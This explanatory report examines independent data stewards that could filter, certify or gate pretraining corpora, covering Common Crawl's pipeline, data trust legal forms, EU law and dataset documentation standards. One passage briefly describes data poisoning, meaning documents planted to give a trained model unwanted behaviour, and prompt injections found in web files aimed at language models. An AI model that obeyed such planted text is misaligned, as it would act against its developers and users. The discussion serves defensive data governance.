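# Third-party data stewards as checkpoints for pretraining safety filtering

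## Training corpora and the places where a steward could intervene

A large language model is a program that predicts text. To build one, a developer collects a corpus, a very large body of documents, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) by adjusting its internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, whether of enzyme chemistry or a private person's address. Fine-tuning, which is later training on a much smaller dataset, mostly shapes how the model uses that knowledge.

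A data steward would be a body, independent of the developer, that curates, filters or certifies a corpus before pretraining. No known organisation does all three and can enforce the result. Developers mostly assemble and filter their corpora in private, often starting from material collected by a few non-profits, companies and research groups. A steward's options depend on how that material reaches a model and who can still remove a document at each step.

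### One page's way into a model

Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to read, so only software can check a whole corpus, and people see only samples. Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because Ai2 published the data and code along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the pretraining mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to finish it.

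Making a corpus involves crawling the web, extracting text from the pages, removing duplicates, filtering for quality, and mixing the result with other sources. Suppose a university laboratory publishes a web page that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, with the lab manager's name and mobile number at the bottom.

The laboratory has the first chance to keep the page out. A site owner can post a robots.txt file listing what crawlers should leave alone, and Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the two lines that turn away CCBot, the crawler behind the most widely used public web archive. Obeying such requests seems to do models little harm, since Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper that found a close-to-zero loss of general knowledge. But only whoever runs the site can use robots.txt, which rules out the lab manager and any biosecurity expert who thinks the method shouldn't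 be in a corpus.

Common Crawl is a non-profit with about 18 staff that has copied a sample of the public web since 2008 and gives the copies away. It reported that its October 2026 crawl contained 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes uncompressed. Its crawler, CCBot, gives priority to sites near the centre of the web's link structure, so a university page has a good chance of being copied. CCBot follows only public links, fills in no forms and uses no cookies. A staff member listed these limits in a forum thread, *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (2022), as ways to stop sensitive data leaking into the archives. They help keep out material behind a login, but not a phone number or a virus protocol on an open page.

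CCBot writes the server's full response into a WARC file, a standard format for web archives. Common Crawl describes these files as append-only and immutable once written, and leaves most filtering to third parties. A removal would therefore have to happen before the file is written to reach every later user of the archive, but no one has examined the text by then.

Removing the page afterwards is much harder, and publishers have been fighting with Common Crawl about it since 2024. According to Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to a critical article in The Atlantic, staff do not edit old WARC files. They drop the addresses from later crawls and hide them in the public search tools, but anyone who downloads an older archive still gets the page. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Common Crawl has modified no content files since 2016. It also reports that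 Common Crawl's attorney told a rights group in December 2024 that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". The two reports are hard to reconcile unless "removed" meant hidden from the index.

In September 2025, Common Crawl began publishing the legal opt-out requests it receives so that downstream users would know which material owners want excluded, but those users decide whether to act on the list (Common Crawl, 2025). In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) found that the list included the BBC, Reuters and The Washington Post, plus more than 900 news sites under one trade association's entry. In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl also delete what it already holds. Common Crawl's director declined to comment on that letter, according to Search Engine Journal's *US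 Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. MediaPost reports that another trade body, the News/Media Alliance, wants terms of use that forbid all AI uses of the archive.

From here, whoever builds a corpus from the archive controls what happens to the virus page. Two especially influential open recipes are FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from the company Hugging Face, and DCLM, a research project that compares ways of filtering web text. *CuraWeb* (2026) follows the early steps of both. A program extracts the main text from each web page and discards headers, footers and advertisements. This may accidentally remove the manager's phone number if the program misclassifies it as a footer.

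Filters next remove documents from the corpus. Some filters are hand-written rules. Others use a classifier, a model that scores a document for some property, and apply a threshold to the score. For example, *CuraWeb* keeps a document only if its language classifier is more than 50% confident that the text is English. Some pipelines also mask personal data. The Turkish model project *MoganBert-TR* (2026) does this in the same pass as its quality checks.

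The filtering that curators call safety filtering can be quite modest. *AICC* (2025), which follows an established recipe, uses lists of banned addresses and keywords, and the address list in *CuraWeb* targets spam and adult sites. A virus protocol on a university's site would probably pass both. It may even score well on quality, because *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a classifier that treats educational and information-dense writing as high quality, and a clear laboratory protocol is both. A steward who wanted to exclude such pages could not rely on ordinary quality filtering and might have to counteract it.

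Deduplication removes copies. Exact duplicates are easy to find. For near copies, curators commonly use MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and computes a set of short fingerprints from them. Two documents agree on any one fingerprint with probability *s*, their similarity: of all the distinct runs that occur in either document, the share that occur in both. *MoganBert-TR* groups the fingerprints into 14 buckets of 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 match in at least one bucket. The chance of that is

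1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 92% for documents with a similarity of 0.8 and only about 5% at 0.5. So if a blogger quotes the virus protocol inside a longer post, deduplication will almost certainly treat the post as a separate document. Deleting the laboratory's page leaves the blogger's copy in, and a steward has to catch it on its content.

These steps discard most of the web. *CuraWeb* began with 184.9 billion documents; exact deduplication left 41.4 billion, and the address list removed another 2.3 billion. Ettinger and colleagues went from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. A safety filter could remove many millions of documents with little effect on the size of the corpus by comparison. The harm would depend on which documents it removed, since a careless filter would strip out ordinary virology.

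Finally, the developer decides how heavily to sample each source. Common Crawl says its filtered text made up more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), while Search Engine Journal gives 60%. The first figure is Common Crawl's share of the available tokens and the second is its share of the tokens used in training, which is lower because OpenAI sampled books and Wikipedia more heavily than their size alone would suggest. For Olmo 3, Ai2 repeated documents that it rated highly for quality, so a hazardous page with a high rating might appear in training several times.

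The training run for the larger Olmo 3 model took Ai2 about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Ai2 added two smaller collections during the run, one of 100 billion tokens aimed at skills such as mathematics and code, and another of up to 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. A steward who had inspected only the main mix would have missed both.

### The intermediaries that exist

Several organisations already do part of a steward's work, though mostly for other reasons. Common Crawl collects and preserves web pages and applies "as few restrictions as possible" to the data. Jen English of Common Crawl told a prospective commercial user in *Inquiry About Accessing Common Crawl Data for Commercial Use* (2025) that the foundation does not and cannot license the contents of the pages, so it cannot settle copyright questions for users. Common Crawl recently added annotations from IBM that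 mark pages by quality and by topic, including medicine and technology, which users can choose to filter on. A steward could publish hazard labels in the same way without changing the archive, although developers would be free to ignore them.

Hugging Face, Ai2 and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, go further and publish finished corpora. They remove duplicates and poor text and make their choices visible. Ai2 released both the exact Olmo 3 mix and the 9-trillion-token pool it was selected from, so outsiders can see what the final selection left out. EleutherAI built The Pile, an early open corpus, and led work on *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which includes only public-domain and openly licensed text. The curators set the quality threshold for its web pages extremely low, to remove little besides noise. A list on Ai2's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models* adds duties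 that matter once a dataset is public: redacting personal data, honouring opt-outs, and letting people request removal of their data.

Commercial vendors are less transparent. They include picture agencies such as Getty Images, suppliers of specialised training data such as Scale AI, and general data marketplaces. Sometimes even the identity of the sellers is disputed. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Open Future (2025) observes that most generative models are built on the open web, while access to restricted, proprietary data gives some of them an advantage. A steward that covered only the open web would leave the proprietary part of a leading developer's corpus unchecked.

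Even among open corpora, curators don't have to follow one another's removals. *MoganBert-TR* refiltered the Turkish part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, then fetched more recent months directly from Common Crawl. *Decouple Searching from Training* combined FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, Ai2's Dolma and other sets into a new collection. If Hugging Face deleted the virus page, the page could come back through any of the other corpora or from Common Crawl's raw archive.

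### Data as something to govern

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, give the fullest account of why this happens and what policymakers might do. They trace a supply chain from the people who produce data, through aggregators, processors and vendors, to developers and evaluators, and name five properties that make data awkward to control:

- One party's use leaves as much for everyone else.
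- Once data is online, its owner can hardly withhold it.
- Copies cost almost nothing.
- Attackers can plant harmful material in it.
- People can move and use it out of sight, on nothing more than a hard drive.

"Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models" surveys 15 governance mechanisms and proposes five that it describes as underexplored. Producers of dangerous data would embed canary tokens, unique strings that show a model was trained on the data if they later appear in its output. Developers would have to run automated filters over training data. Above some threshold, developers and vendors would have to disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator. Developers and vendors would also have to secure those datasets, and the algorithms that generate synthetic data, against theft and tampering. Vendors would have to verify who is buying certain datasets and tell the government.

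This proposal stops short of an independent steward, because the developer still runs the filter and the outside evaluator only receives a disclosure. Hausenloy and colleagues also decline to define harmful content for everyone. Their example is racist text, which a developer may want to remove but which a model may need to have seen to recognise racism. They would make such decisions public and accountable. A steward that filters has to choose a definition, and would need some standing to do so.

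Synthetic data, text that models generate, worries them most. A developer can produce it internally, so it never passes through the supply chain where a steward could inspect it. A model without its final safety training could write the same material that a filter had removed from the web data. In 2024 they judged synthetic data not yet a viable replacement for human text, and they cited estimates that public human text could run out between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data has since become common in training. Ettinger and colleagues put reasoning traces into Olmo 3's later pretraining data and synthetic examples into its fine-tuning data. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that it could undermine both data and compute governance, though they also see uses for it in correcting bias and reinforcing chosen values. A steward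 would therefore need to inspect the generated text as well as the web crawl, and only the developer has that text.

### Four roles and three targets

"Steward" can mean several jobs, which require very different amounts of power.

| Role | What the steward does | Closest existing thing | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curator | Selects documents and publishes a corpus | Hugging Face, Ai2, EleutherAI | Money and skill; developers may ignore the result |
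| Filter operator | Runs filters over a corpus that someone else assembled | Common Crawl's published labels, in part | Access to the developer's raw data |
| Certifier | Tests a corpus and signs a certificate that it passed specified tests | The evaluator that Hausenloy and colleagues propose | Access to the final corpus, and proof that the developer trained on it |
| Gatekeeper | Stops a training run that lacks a certificate | None known | Legal authority, or control of something the developer cannot do without |

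One body, perhaps a public data trust, could hold several of these roles, but the roles conflict. For example, a certifier that also ran the filter would be evaluating its own work.

The different kinds of material a steward might remove call for different methods. Personal data usually sits in short strings inside otherwise useful documents, so a filter can mask a lab manager's phone number and keep the rest of the page. Hazardous technical content is text or data that could help someone cause mass harm. Often the whole document is hazardous, and judging it takes subject expertise because harmless documents on related topics look so similar.

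Poisoned documents are pages that someone plants in a corpus to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want. The attacker can study the steward's filter and write text that evades it. Hausenloy and colleagues note that attackers can alter commonly scraped sites with few resources. The archive already contains text aimed at AI systems. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files that websites had posted for language models to read, and a few contained prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. These injections target models in use, not pretraining, but they show that people do plant text to manipulate models. A page's origin and the dates it changed may be better evidence of poisoning than its wording, so a steward looking for poisoned pages would want the original crawl records as well as the extracted text.

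### Why check before training

One argument for acting this early is that training is hard to reverse. Once the run is over, the virus protocol's influence is spread through the model's parameters, and the sure way to remove it is to train again without the protocol. For Olmo 3, that would mean repeating most of a 56-day project that Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, and the largest commercial models cost far more. Hausenloy and colleagues add that model evaluations can overlook capabilities and that existing methods for correcting dangerous ones are imperfect, whereas filtering removes the source. They give little evidence for this. They also concede that some capabilities may not trace back to particular training examples, in which case removing documents would be less effective than they suggest, so experiments are needed to determine how much filtering achieves.

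The other argument, which has better support, is that outsiders have little way to tell whether a developer has filtered thoroughly, badly or not at all. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes training data as the thing developers are most opaque about. Governments have started to respond. China requires training data to be lawfully sourced, and the EU requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. An independent body with access to the corpus could check which filter ran, at what threshold, and what it missed, which a summary does not allow.

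The size of a model is a poor guide to its risk, which is another argument for looking at data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules aimed at the largest models leave a loophole, since smaller ones can match them when the data is good enough. But this also weakens the case for a pretraining checkpoint. If a small, well-chosen dataset can add that much capability, someone could supply the missing knowledge afterwards by fine-tuning, and no steward could block this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

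For large pretraining runs, a gatekeeper could probably control hardware more easily than data. *The Conscience Fallacy* accepts that data is hard to police but points out that training on it at scale takes computing power, which can be detected, counted and withheld. Requiring a certificate before any large cluster starts a pretraining run would at least give someone a point at which to intervene.

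## Giving a steward a legal form and powers

A developer that is refused a certificate will want someone to overrule the steward, and people who think the steward approved a dangerous corpus may want to sue it. The steward's legal form determines who can overrule it and who can sue it. Its power to refuse a developer a certificate often has to come from a source other than its legal form.

Most writing on data stewards describes a job other than safety filtering. Verhulst (2025) finds in *Data Stewardship Decoded* that people use "data stewardship" to mean a set of skills, a role inside an organisation, an intermediary organisation or a set of principles. The intermediary is closest to a pretraining steward, but its purpose is to get privately held data reused responsibly for the public good. A safety steward would also have to withhold data, sometimes against the wishes of both the people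 who wrote it and the developer.

### Four legal forms

The popular term "data trust" does little to narrow the choice of legal form. Paprica, Sutherland and colleagues (2020), in *Essential Requirements for Establishing and Operating Data Trusts*, trace the attention it gets to a 2017 report on growing the UK's AI industry. That report said data trusts were "not legal entities or institutions" but repeatable ways of sharing data. By 2020 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, was defining a data trust as something that provides "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", which sounds very much like a legal entity. Paprica and colleagues list nine other labels for similar arrangements, including data clubs and data safe havens.

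The table compares legal forms on the points that matter for a steward. It gives the usual position in common-law countries such as the UK, though details vary.

| Form | Who can instruct it | Who can sue it | Can it refuse a developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiduciary trust | Nobody from day to day; the trust deed and a duty to the beneficiaries bind the trustees | Beneficiaries, or a public official such as an attorney general if the trust is charitable | Yes, for data or rights that the trustees hold |
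| Cooperative | Its members, by voting and through the board they elect | Members, and anyone it has a contract with | Yes, for members' data, if the members agree |
| Contractual intermediary | Its owners, within the contracts it has signed | The other parties to those contracts | Only as far as the contracts allow |
| Public agency | The legislature, by statute, and sometimes a minister | People its decisions directly affect, through judicial review | Yes, if a statute says so, even for data it has never held |

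A trust, a cooperative or a contractual intermediary could withhold its own copy of the university web page with the virus protocol and the lab manager's phone number, but the developer could then crawl the page from the university's site. Only a public agency with statutory authority could forbid the developer to train on a copy the developer had collected itself.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes data trusts in which the trustee has a fiduciary duty to the people the data is about, meaning that the trustee must put their interests ahead of its own. This works well for the phone number, because under European and British data protection law the lab manager has rights over it, including a right to erasure in some circumstances, and could ask a trustee to exercise them. But the protocol's authors probably want people to read it, and removing it would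 protect strangers who contributed no data and have no claim on the trustee. A trust that removed hazardous text would need the public as its beneficiary, or a charitable purpose written into its deed.

A trust also needs property or rights for its trustees to hold, and English law does not generally treat information as property. A data trust would therefore have to hold copyrights, contractual rights or a mandate to exercise people's data rights. It would have none of these for most web content.

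Cooperatives have a similar difficulty with outsiders. Garrido-Merchán compares them to credit unions because the members own the organisation that curates and analyses their data. A cooperative of virologists might be good at spotting a dangerous protocol, but its members would be voting on whether to restrict their own work.

Contracts are quick to set up and can cover almost anything the parties agree on. Their weakness is that the parties can also agree to change them. If a steward and a developer quietly loosened a filter's threshold, a member of the public usually could not sue under the contract.

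### A national trust for training data

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a national public data trust that would combine several of these powers, based in a country with a lot of AI development, such as the US or the UK. Their main concern is economic. Companies train models on text and pictures that the public made, keep most of the profit, and leave others to deal with lost jobs and a web filling up with low-quality generated text. A trust that controlled access to most of the data would have a great deal of bargaining power, whereas one person who withholds their data has none, because a few data points hardly affect a model.

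The trust would begin by building its own corpus from a continual crawl of the web, perhaps starting from Common Crawl and working with a group such as EleutherAI. It would have to follow copyright and privacy law. Where a site forbids crawling or its users have chosen restrictive licences, the trust would ask the platform to let users opt in. It would also collect human feedback data, meaning the example answers and ratings that developers pay workers to produce for fine-tuning.

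Email and social media posts are harder to get because companies such as Google and Meta hold them privately. Chan and colleagues suggest that these companies could offer each user the option to transfer their data to the trust, though they expect many people would ignore it. They also suggest that the government could order the transfer, which they acknowledge may seem radical, but they consider public control better than unaccountable private control. Collecting this data would be an odd way for a safety steward to begin, since the trust would gather in one place much of the personal data that it ought to keep out of models.

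The trust would then curate and document its data, looking for errors, poisoned documents, personal information and illicit material. "Whenever possible" it would store data that poses safety risks separately from the main pretraining set. Chan and colleagues prefer this to deletion because developers may need such data, for example violent pictures to build a filter against them. A diverse panel of experts from several disciplines, with explicit representation of marginalised communities, would do or supervise the sorting. The trust would record a justification for every significant decision.

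This part of the proposal bears most directly on safety filtering, but it is only one paragraph long. Chan and colleagues set no test for what counts as a safety risk and no rule for who may use the separated data. In practice, the panel would approve categories, classifiers and thresholds rather than individual documents. The mix of people they describe seems well suited to decisions about racist or violent material, but the panel would also need virologists and biosecurity specialists to assess the virus protocol. It would have to be careful about publishing its reasons, because a public list of removed pages that explained why each was dangerous would help people who wanted to misuse them.

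Commercial developers would license the main set and pay a share of their revenue. The money from an image model might go to a fund that makes grants to artists, much as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs goes to Canadian artists. Some of the money could also pay for the trust. The licence could impose other conditions, such as outside audits or limits on how quickly users can generate text. The trust could also help people who want their data erased, since it would know which commercial models had used that data.

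Developers can already crawl the web themselves, so they would need a reason to sign with a steward. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists also rely on it. They suggest three other ways to get developers to participate.

The strongest option is a law that requires the trust's authorisation before anyone trains a commercial model on scraped data. Chan and colleagues propose that the trust check for authorisation when a developer releases a model, and investigate if there is none. By then the developer has already trained the model and may have been using it internally for months. For the trust to work as a checkpoint before pretraining, the law would have to make developers show the authorisation before the training run begins.

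A voluntary label, similar to Fair Trade, would need no such law. It would work only if customers noticed it, cared about it, and spent enough to cover the developer's extra costs. Chan and colleagues are least sure of the last condition. Their certificate would also be narrower than a safety certificate. It would certify that a company had trained only on the trust's data, a claim the trust would have to verify by technical means, but not that the trust had filtered the data well.

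The other incentive is convenience. The trust could spare developers the tedious work of collecting and documenting data, and developers might face less liability for harms traceable to the trust's data. A government could also empower the trust to license the large part of the web that carries no explicit licence. This may be the most promising incentive, because developers could not easily get the same legal protection elsewhere, although copyright holders would surely fight it.

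The trust's economic purpose leaves gaps that a safety steward could not accept. Chan and colleagues are not worried about tracking small developers, who don't cause the imbalance of power that the trust is meant to correct. They give open-source developers a lower priority for similar reasons. But a small team could train an open-weight model on the material that the panel had set aside. Chan and colleagues also recognized in 2023 that synthetic data could erode the trust's bargaining power, and suggested setting it up sooner rather than later, but no country has done so.

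Chan and colleagues want a board that represents many parts of society, regular reports to the legislature, and independence like a central bank's. They leave other governance questions for later, including who could challenge the panel's decisions.

A steward does not have to own the data. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) proposes, among other measures, consortium-funded organisations for monitoring, standards and auditing. Such a body would be closer to a certifier and would avoid the huge task of assembling a national corpus.

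### What European law offers

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 already recognises two kinds of organisation that stand between people who have data and people who want it. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still marks the Act as in force.

A data intermediation service connects the two sides as a neutral third party. It can charge for this, but according to the European Commission, it cannot sell the data or use it to develop its own product. The service must be legally separate from any other business its owner runs. It may also store, convert or anonymise data, but only if the person or company concerned requests or approves this, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal.

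A data altruism organisation collects data that people and companies donate for purposes such as medical research. It must be a non-profit, and people who donate their personal data must give explicit, specific consent that they can later withdraw. One of the first to register was DATALOG, an association in Barcelona that collects data about city life. It offers researchers a protected environment where they can analyse real data but cannot take it off the server. A steward that works this way keeps control of the data because it can shut a researcher out at any time. Chan and colleagues think model training would be infeasible under such an arrangement, so a pretraining steward would have to hand over a copy and rely on the threat of legal action afterwards.

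Few organisations have become intermediaries. In May 2026 the Commission's register listed 33 services in eight countries, including 12 in France and 10 in the Netherlands. Several names suggest a focus on a single sector, such as health, property or space. Sealmetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a software vendor's guide, reports that 100 to 150 services had been expected. It counts only 27, a figure that may be earlier or made on a different basis.

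Neither status suits a steward of pretraining corpora very well. The national trust that Chan and colleagues propose would license a curated corpus for a share of revenue, which looks like profiting from data in a way that an intermediary may not. A data altruism organisation depends on consent, which almost nobody whose words are in a web crawl has given. A European steward that only tested and certified corpora might not need either status, but in that case the Act would give it no powers.

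The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the rules for both kinds of organisation but has not done so yet. Only its part on AI has become law (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). That part took effect in July 2026 and postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act. The part on data is still under negotiation.

The Digital Omnibus would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act and make registration voluntary for intermediaries, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, gives two reasons for voluntary registration: the present rules are too strict for intermediaries to find a sustainable business model, and a voluntary label would be enough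 to let neutral ones stand out. The draft would let an intermediary offer other services within the same company if it kept the functions separate. Governments could fund intermediaries and data altruism organisations that are legally separate from them.

National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft in June with their own new rules on data intermediation. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and any part of the text could still change in the talks that follow.

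European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that voluntary registration could make the trust label nominal. This objection seems right for safety filtering. A voluntary label can help a careful developer find a careful supplier, but it doesn't stop careless developers from using suppliers without one. The funding rule, however, might help a public-interest steward get started.

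A different clause, which could matter more, would state explicitly that developers may process personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", a ground that does not require consent. Cornelißen reports that the governments want this clause. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, though lawyers dispute whether they can. If the clause becomes law, a trust that pools people's consent will have less bargaining power, because developers will have a firmer legal basis for processing personal data without consent.

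### What the experiments tried

The Open Data Institute ran three data trust pilots over the winter of 2018–19 with the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. In one, conservation groups considered pooling wildlife images to train software that would help border officers recognise illegally traded animals. In another, food companies looked at sharing figures on waste. The third, with the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority, covered city data such as parking and energy use. The work ended with published designs and recommendations in April 2019. None of the pilots produced an operating trust, so no trustee had to turn down a user. The institute's legal advisers concluded that trust law was a poor fit for the purpose.

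Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to go further. It won the right in 2017 to plan a district on Toronto's waterfront, and in 2018 it proposed an independent trust to govern data that sensors would collect there. Under its 2019 plan, anyone who wanted to collect or use such data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have needed the trust's approval. This was the closest any of these projects came to a checkpoint, though Sidewalk Labs was in the awkward position of having designed the trust and being its likely first applicant. Sidewalk Labs gave up the trust in an October 2019 agreement with Waterfront Toronto, the public body in charge of the site, so the trust never considered an application. The company abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

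The Canadian exercise that Paprica and colleagues report was a meeting. On 3 December 2019, 19 people from 15 organisations and initiatives, most of them concerned with public health data, spent six hours in Toronto working out what a data trust cannot do without. The organisers left out commercial data-sharing ventures so that no single company could dominate. Participants listed everything that might be essential and then crossed off whatever a working trust could manage without. Twelve requirements survived, including:

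- legal authority to collect, hold and share the data
- a stated purpose, and a governing body that answers for its decisions
- a continuing process for identifying and managing risks
- training for every user, and an agreement that provides for monitoring and penalties
- early and continuing engagement with the public

The meeting produced non-binding guidance. Much of it would carry over to a pretraining steward, but the parts on legal authority and punishment would cause trouble. Paprica and colleagues expect legal authority to come from legislation, consent or the approval of a research ethics board. A steward of web text could not realistically get consent from millions of authors, and commercial pretraining does not normally go before an ethics board, so the steward would probably need legislation. For punishment, Paprica and colleagues point to UK Biobank, a large store of health data,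 which can cut off a researcher who breaks the rules and also the researcher's whole institution. That threat works on people who will need more data later, but a developer that already has a copy of the corpus has less to lose.

The Choral Data Trust Experiment is the only one of the four that governed a dataset people used to train AI. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 British choirs singing from a specially written songbook. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI worked with the artists to train models on the recordings for an exhibition at Serpentine, a London gallery, in autumn 2024.

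Serpentine set up an intermediary to act for the singers, with a team of curators, lawyers and a data steward. The steward first held online meetings to explain how training works. A survey then drew more than 100 responses from all 15 choirs. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making the model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training on the recordings. Far more respondents cared about credit for their choir (92%) than for themselves (34%). An ordinary opt-out would have missed both preferences, since each person can only give a single yes or no.

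The team then put possible licence terms to an online vote. The 37 participants cast more than 700 votes on individual statements and fell into three groups. One was fairly relaxed about reuse, and the other two were wary of public sharing and commercial use. Even so, 90% agreed to share the dataset with users who follow the licence, and about 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credit the choirs and pass on the same terms. With 37 voters out of hundreds of singers, these figures are a rough guide at best.

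Under the contractual design, a company called Serpentine LLC would act as the intermediary and enforce an agreement with the singers covering permitted uses, security, credit and payment. Soloists, whose voices can identify them, could also give the company a mandate to exercise their data protection rights. This is a workable answer to the lab manager's problem because one organisation can pursue erasure for many people at once.

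Its independence was limited, though. Serpentine ran the intermediary and had commissioned the exhibition that needed the models, and the steward was one of the two people who led the experiment. The singers mostly influenced later uses, because the survey told them the recordings would be used to train a model. The experiment was still under way when Ding and colleagues wrote in late 2024, and the team planned to use the results to negotiate licences and release with the developers. They suggested a standard Creative Commons licence if the dataset was released. That would match the vote, but it would give up the power to refuse any developer that accepted the terms.

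The four projects dealt with consent, sharing and bargaining. None of them removed a document because of what a model might learn from it, and the choirs' recordings, made from scratch with willing singers, contained nothing hazardous for the steward to find. There is fairly good evidence that an intermediary can collect people's preferences and write them into a contract, but these projects provide no evidence on whether a steward can define hazardous content or enforce a refusal when a developer has money at stake.

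Someone could test the first of these without a new law. A panel like the one Chan and colleagues describe could write exclusion rules for Ai2's published Olmo 3 pool, have engineers run them, and report how often its members disagreed about borderline documents. Testing a steward's power to refuse would require either a developer that agrees to accept a refusal or a statute that makes the refusal binding.

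## Documenting what a corpus contains

Once a steward has applied a rule for excluding virus protocols, developers and regulators will know the corpus mostly through its documentation. The documentation should therefore include what the filter removed, by what rule, and how well it worked. How well it worked is the easiest to leave out. A filter that catches 20% of hazardous documents can have the same one-line description as one that catches 95%.

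### What the standards ask for

The people who designed the main documentation standards had other worries, chiefly bias, licensing and whether others could find and reuse the data.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components normally come with detailed information, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief*. A dataset's creators answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. The cleaning questions cover whether the creators removed any records or kept the raw data, and whether others can get the software they used. Full answers might let a reader reconstruct the filter's rule, but no question covers how much unwanted material the filter missed.

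The Dataset Nutrition Label, also from 2018, is a shorter format modeled on food labels and meant for people deciding whether to use a dataset. Later versions prominently display intended uses and warnings. A dataset's owner could use a warning to say that a safety filter covered only English, but the format doesn't require this.

Data Cards, which Google researchers published in 2022, are more detailed. The team that made the dataset answers questions at three levels, nicknamed telescopes (a quick overview), periscopes (technical detail) and microscopes (the reasons and assumptions behind decisions). Google's template has space for the criteria used to exclude data and for risks that remain after cleaning. Of all the forms, this comes closest to covering how well a filter worked, though a team could fill the space with one vague sentence.

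Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence in a standard way, mainly so that software such as search engines and training tools can read them. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which ran the British data trust pilots, says it makes datasets easier to find and results easier to reproduce. Hosting sites can generate much of a Croissant file automatically. An optional extension adds text fields for how the creators processed the data and what its limitations are. Software can check that someone has filled in those fields, but not that the answers are true.

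In 2024, the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, released its provenance standards for businesses that buy or share data. The supplier fills in 22 fields on the data's source, history and permitted use, including the licence, evidence of consent and any privacy technology applied. None of the fields covers hazardous content.

The newest effort tries to put numbers on quality. ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from a European standards body, defines 18 metrics, most of them with formulas. Two of the metrics, lineage and traceability, concern a dataset's history. The lineage score is

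lineage = (data elements with a fully documented history ÷ all critical data elements) × 100%

In one ETSI example, a financial firm has documented 95 of its 100 critical data elements, so it scores 95%. This score measures only how much is documented, so a developer who fully documented a useless safety filter would score 100%.

ETSI's metric for label quality, the share of labels that match an expert's judgement, looks more promising. A steward could apply it by treating "remove" and "keep" as labels, but would have to report recall and the false-positive rate separately because hazardous documents are rare. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a filter that removes nothing would score 99.9% on ETSI's metric.

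The metrics also suit tables better than web text. ETSI measures anonymity by finding the smallest group of records that share the same identifying details. If that group has *k* records, the re-identification risk is 1/*k*. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a trial on American census data in which age, race, sex and country were enough to single out some people. The calculation needs data arranged in columns, so it doesn't cover personal details in ordinary text, such as a lab manager's phone number at the bottom of a web page.

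ETSI expects data owners to score their own datasets and report the results. It has published the scoring metrics in a non-binding technical report and recommends turning them into a formal specification with standard test methods.

| Standard | Who fills it in | What was filtered? | By what rule? | How well did it work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasheets for Datasets | The dataset's creators | Yes, in free text | Often, if the creators share their software | No question on this |
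| Dataset Nutrition Label | The dataset's owners or creators | Only if they mention it | Unlikely | Only if they add a warning |
| Data Cards | The team that made the dataset | Yes | Yes, in free text | In part, as remaining risks |
| Croissant | Creators, with help from hosting sites | In an optional field | In an optional field | No dedicated field |
| Data and Trust Alliance | The data's supplier | Privacy measures only | No | No |
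| ETSI metrics | The data's owner | If the owner documents it | If the owner documents it | Possible with changes to the label metric |

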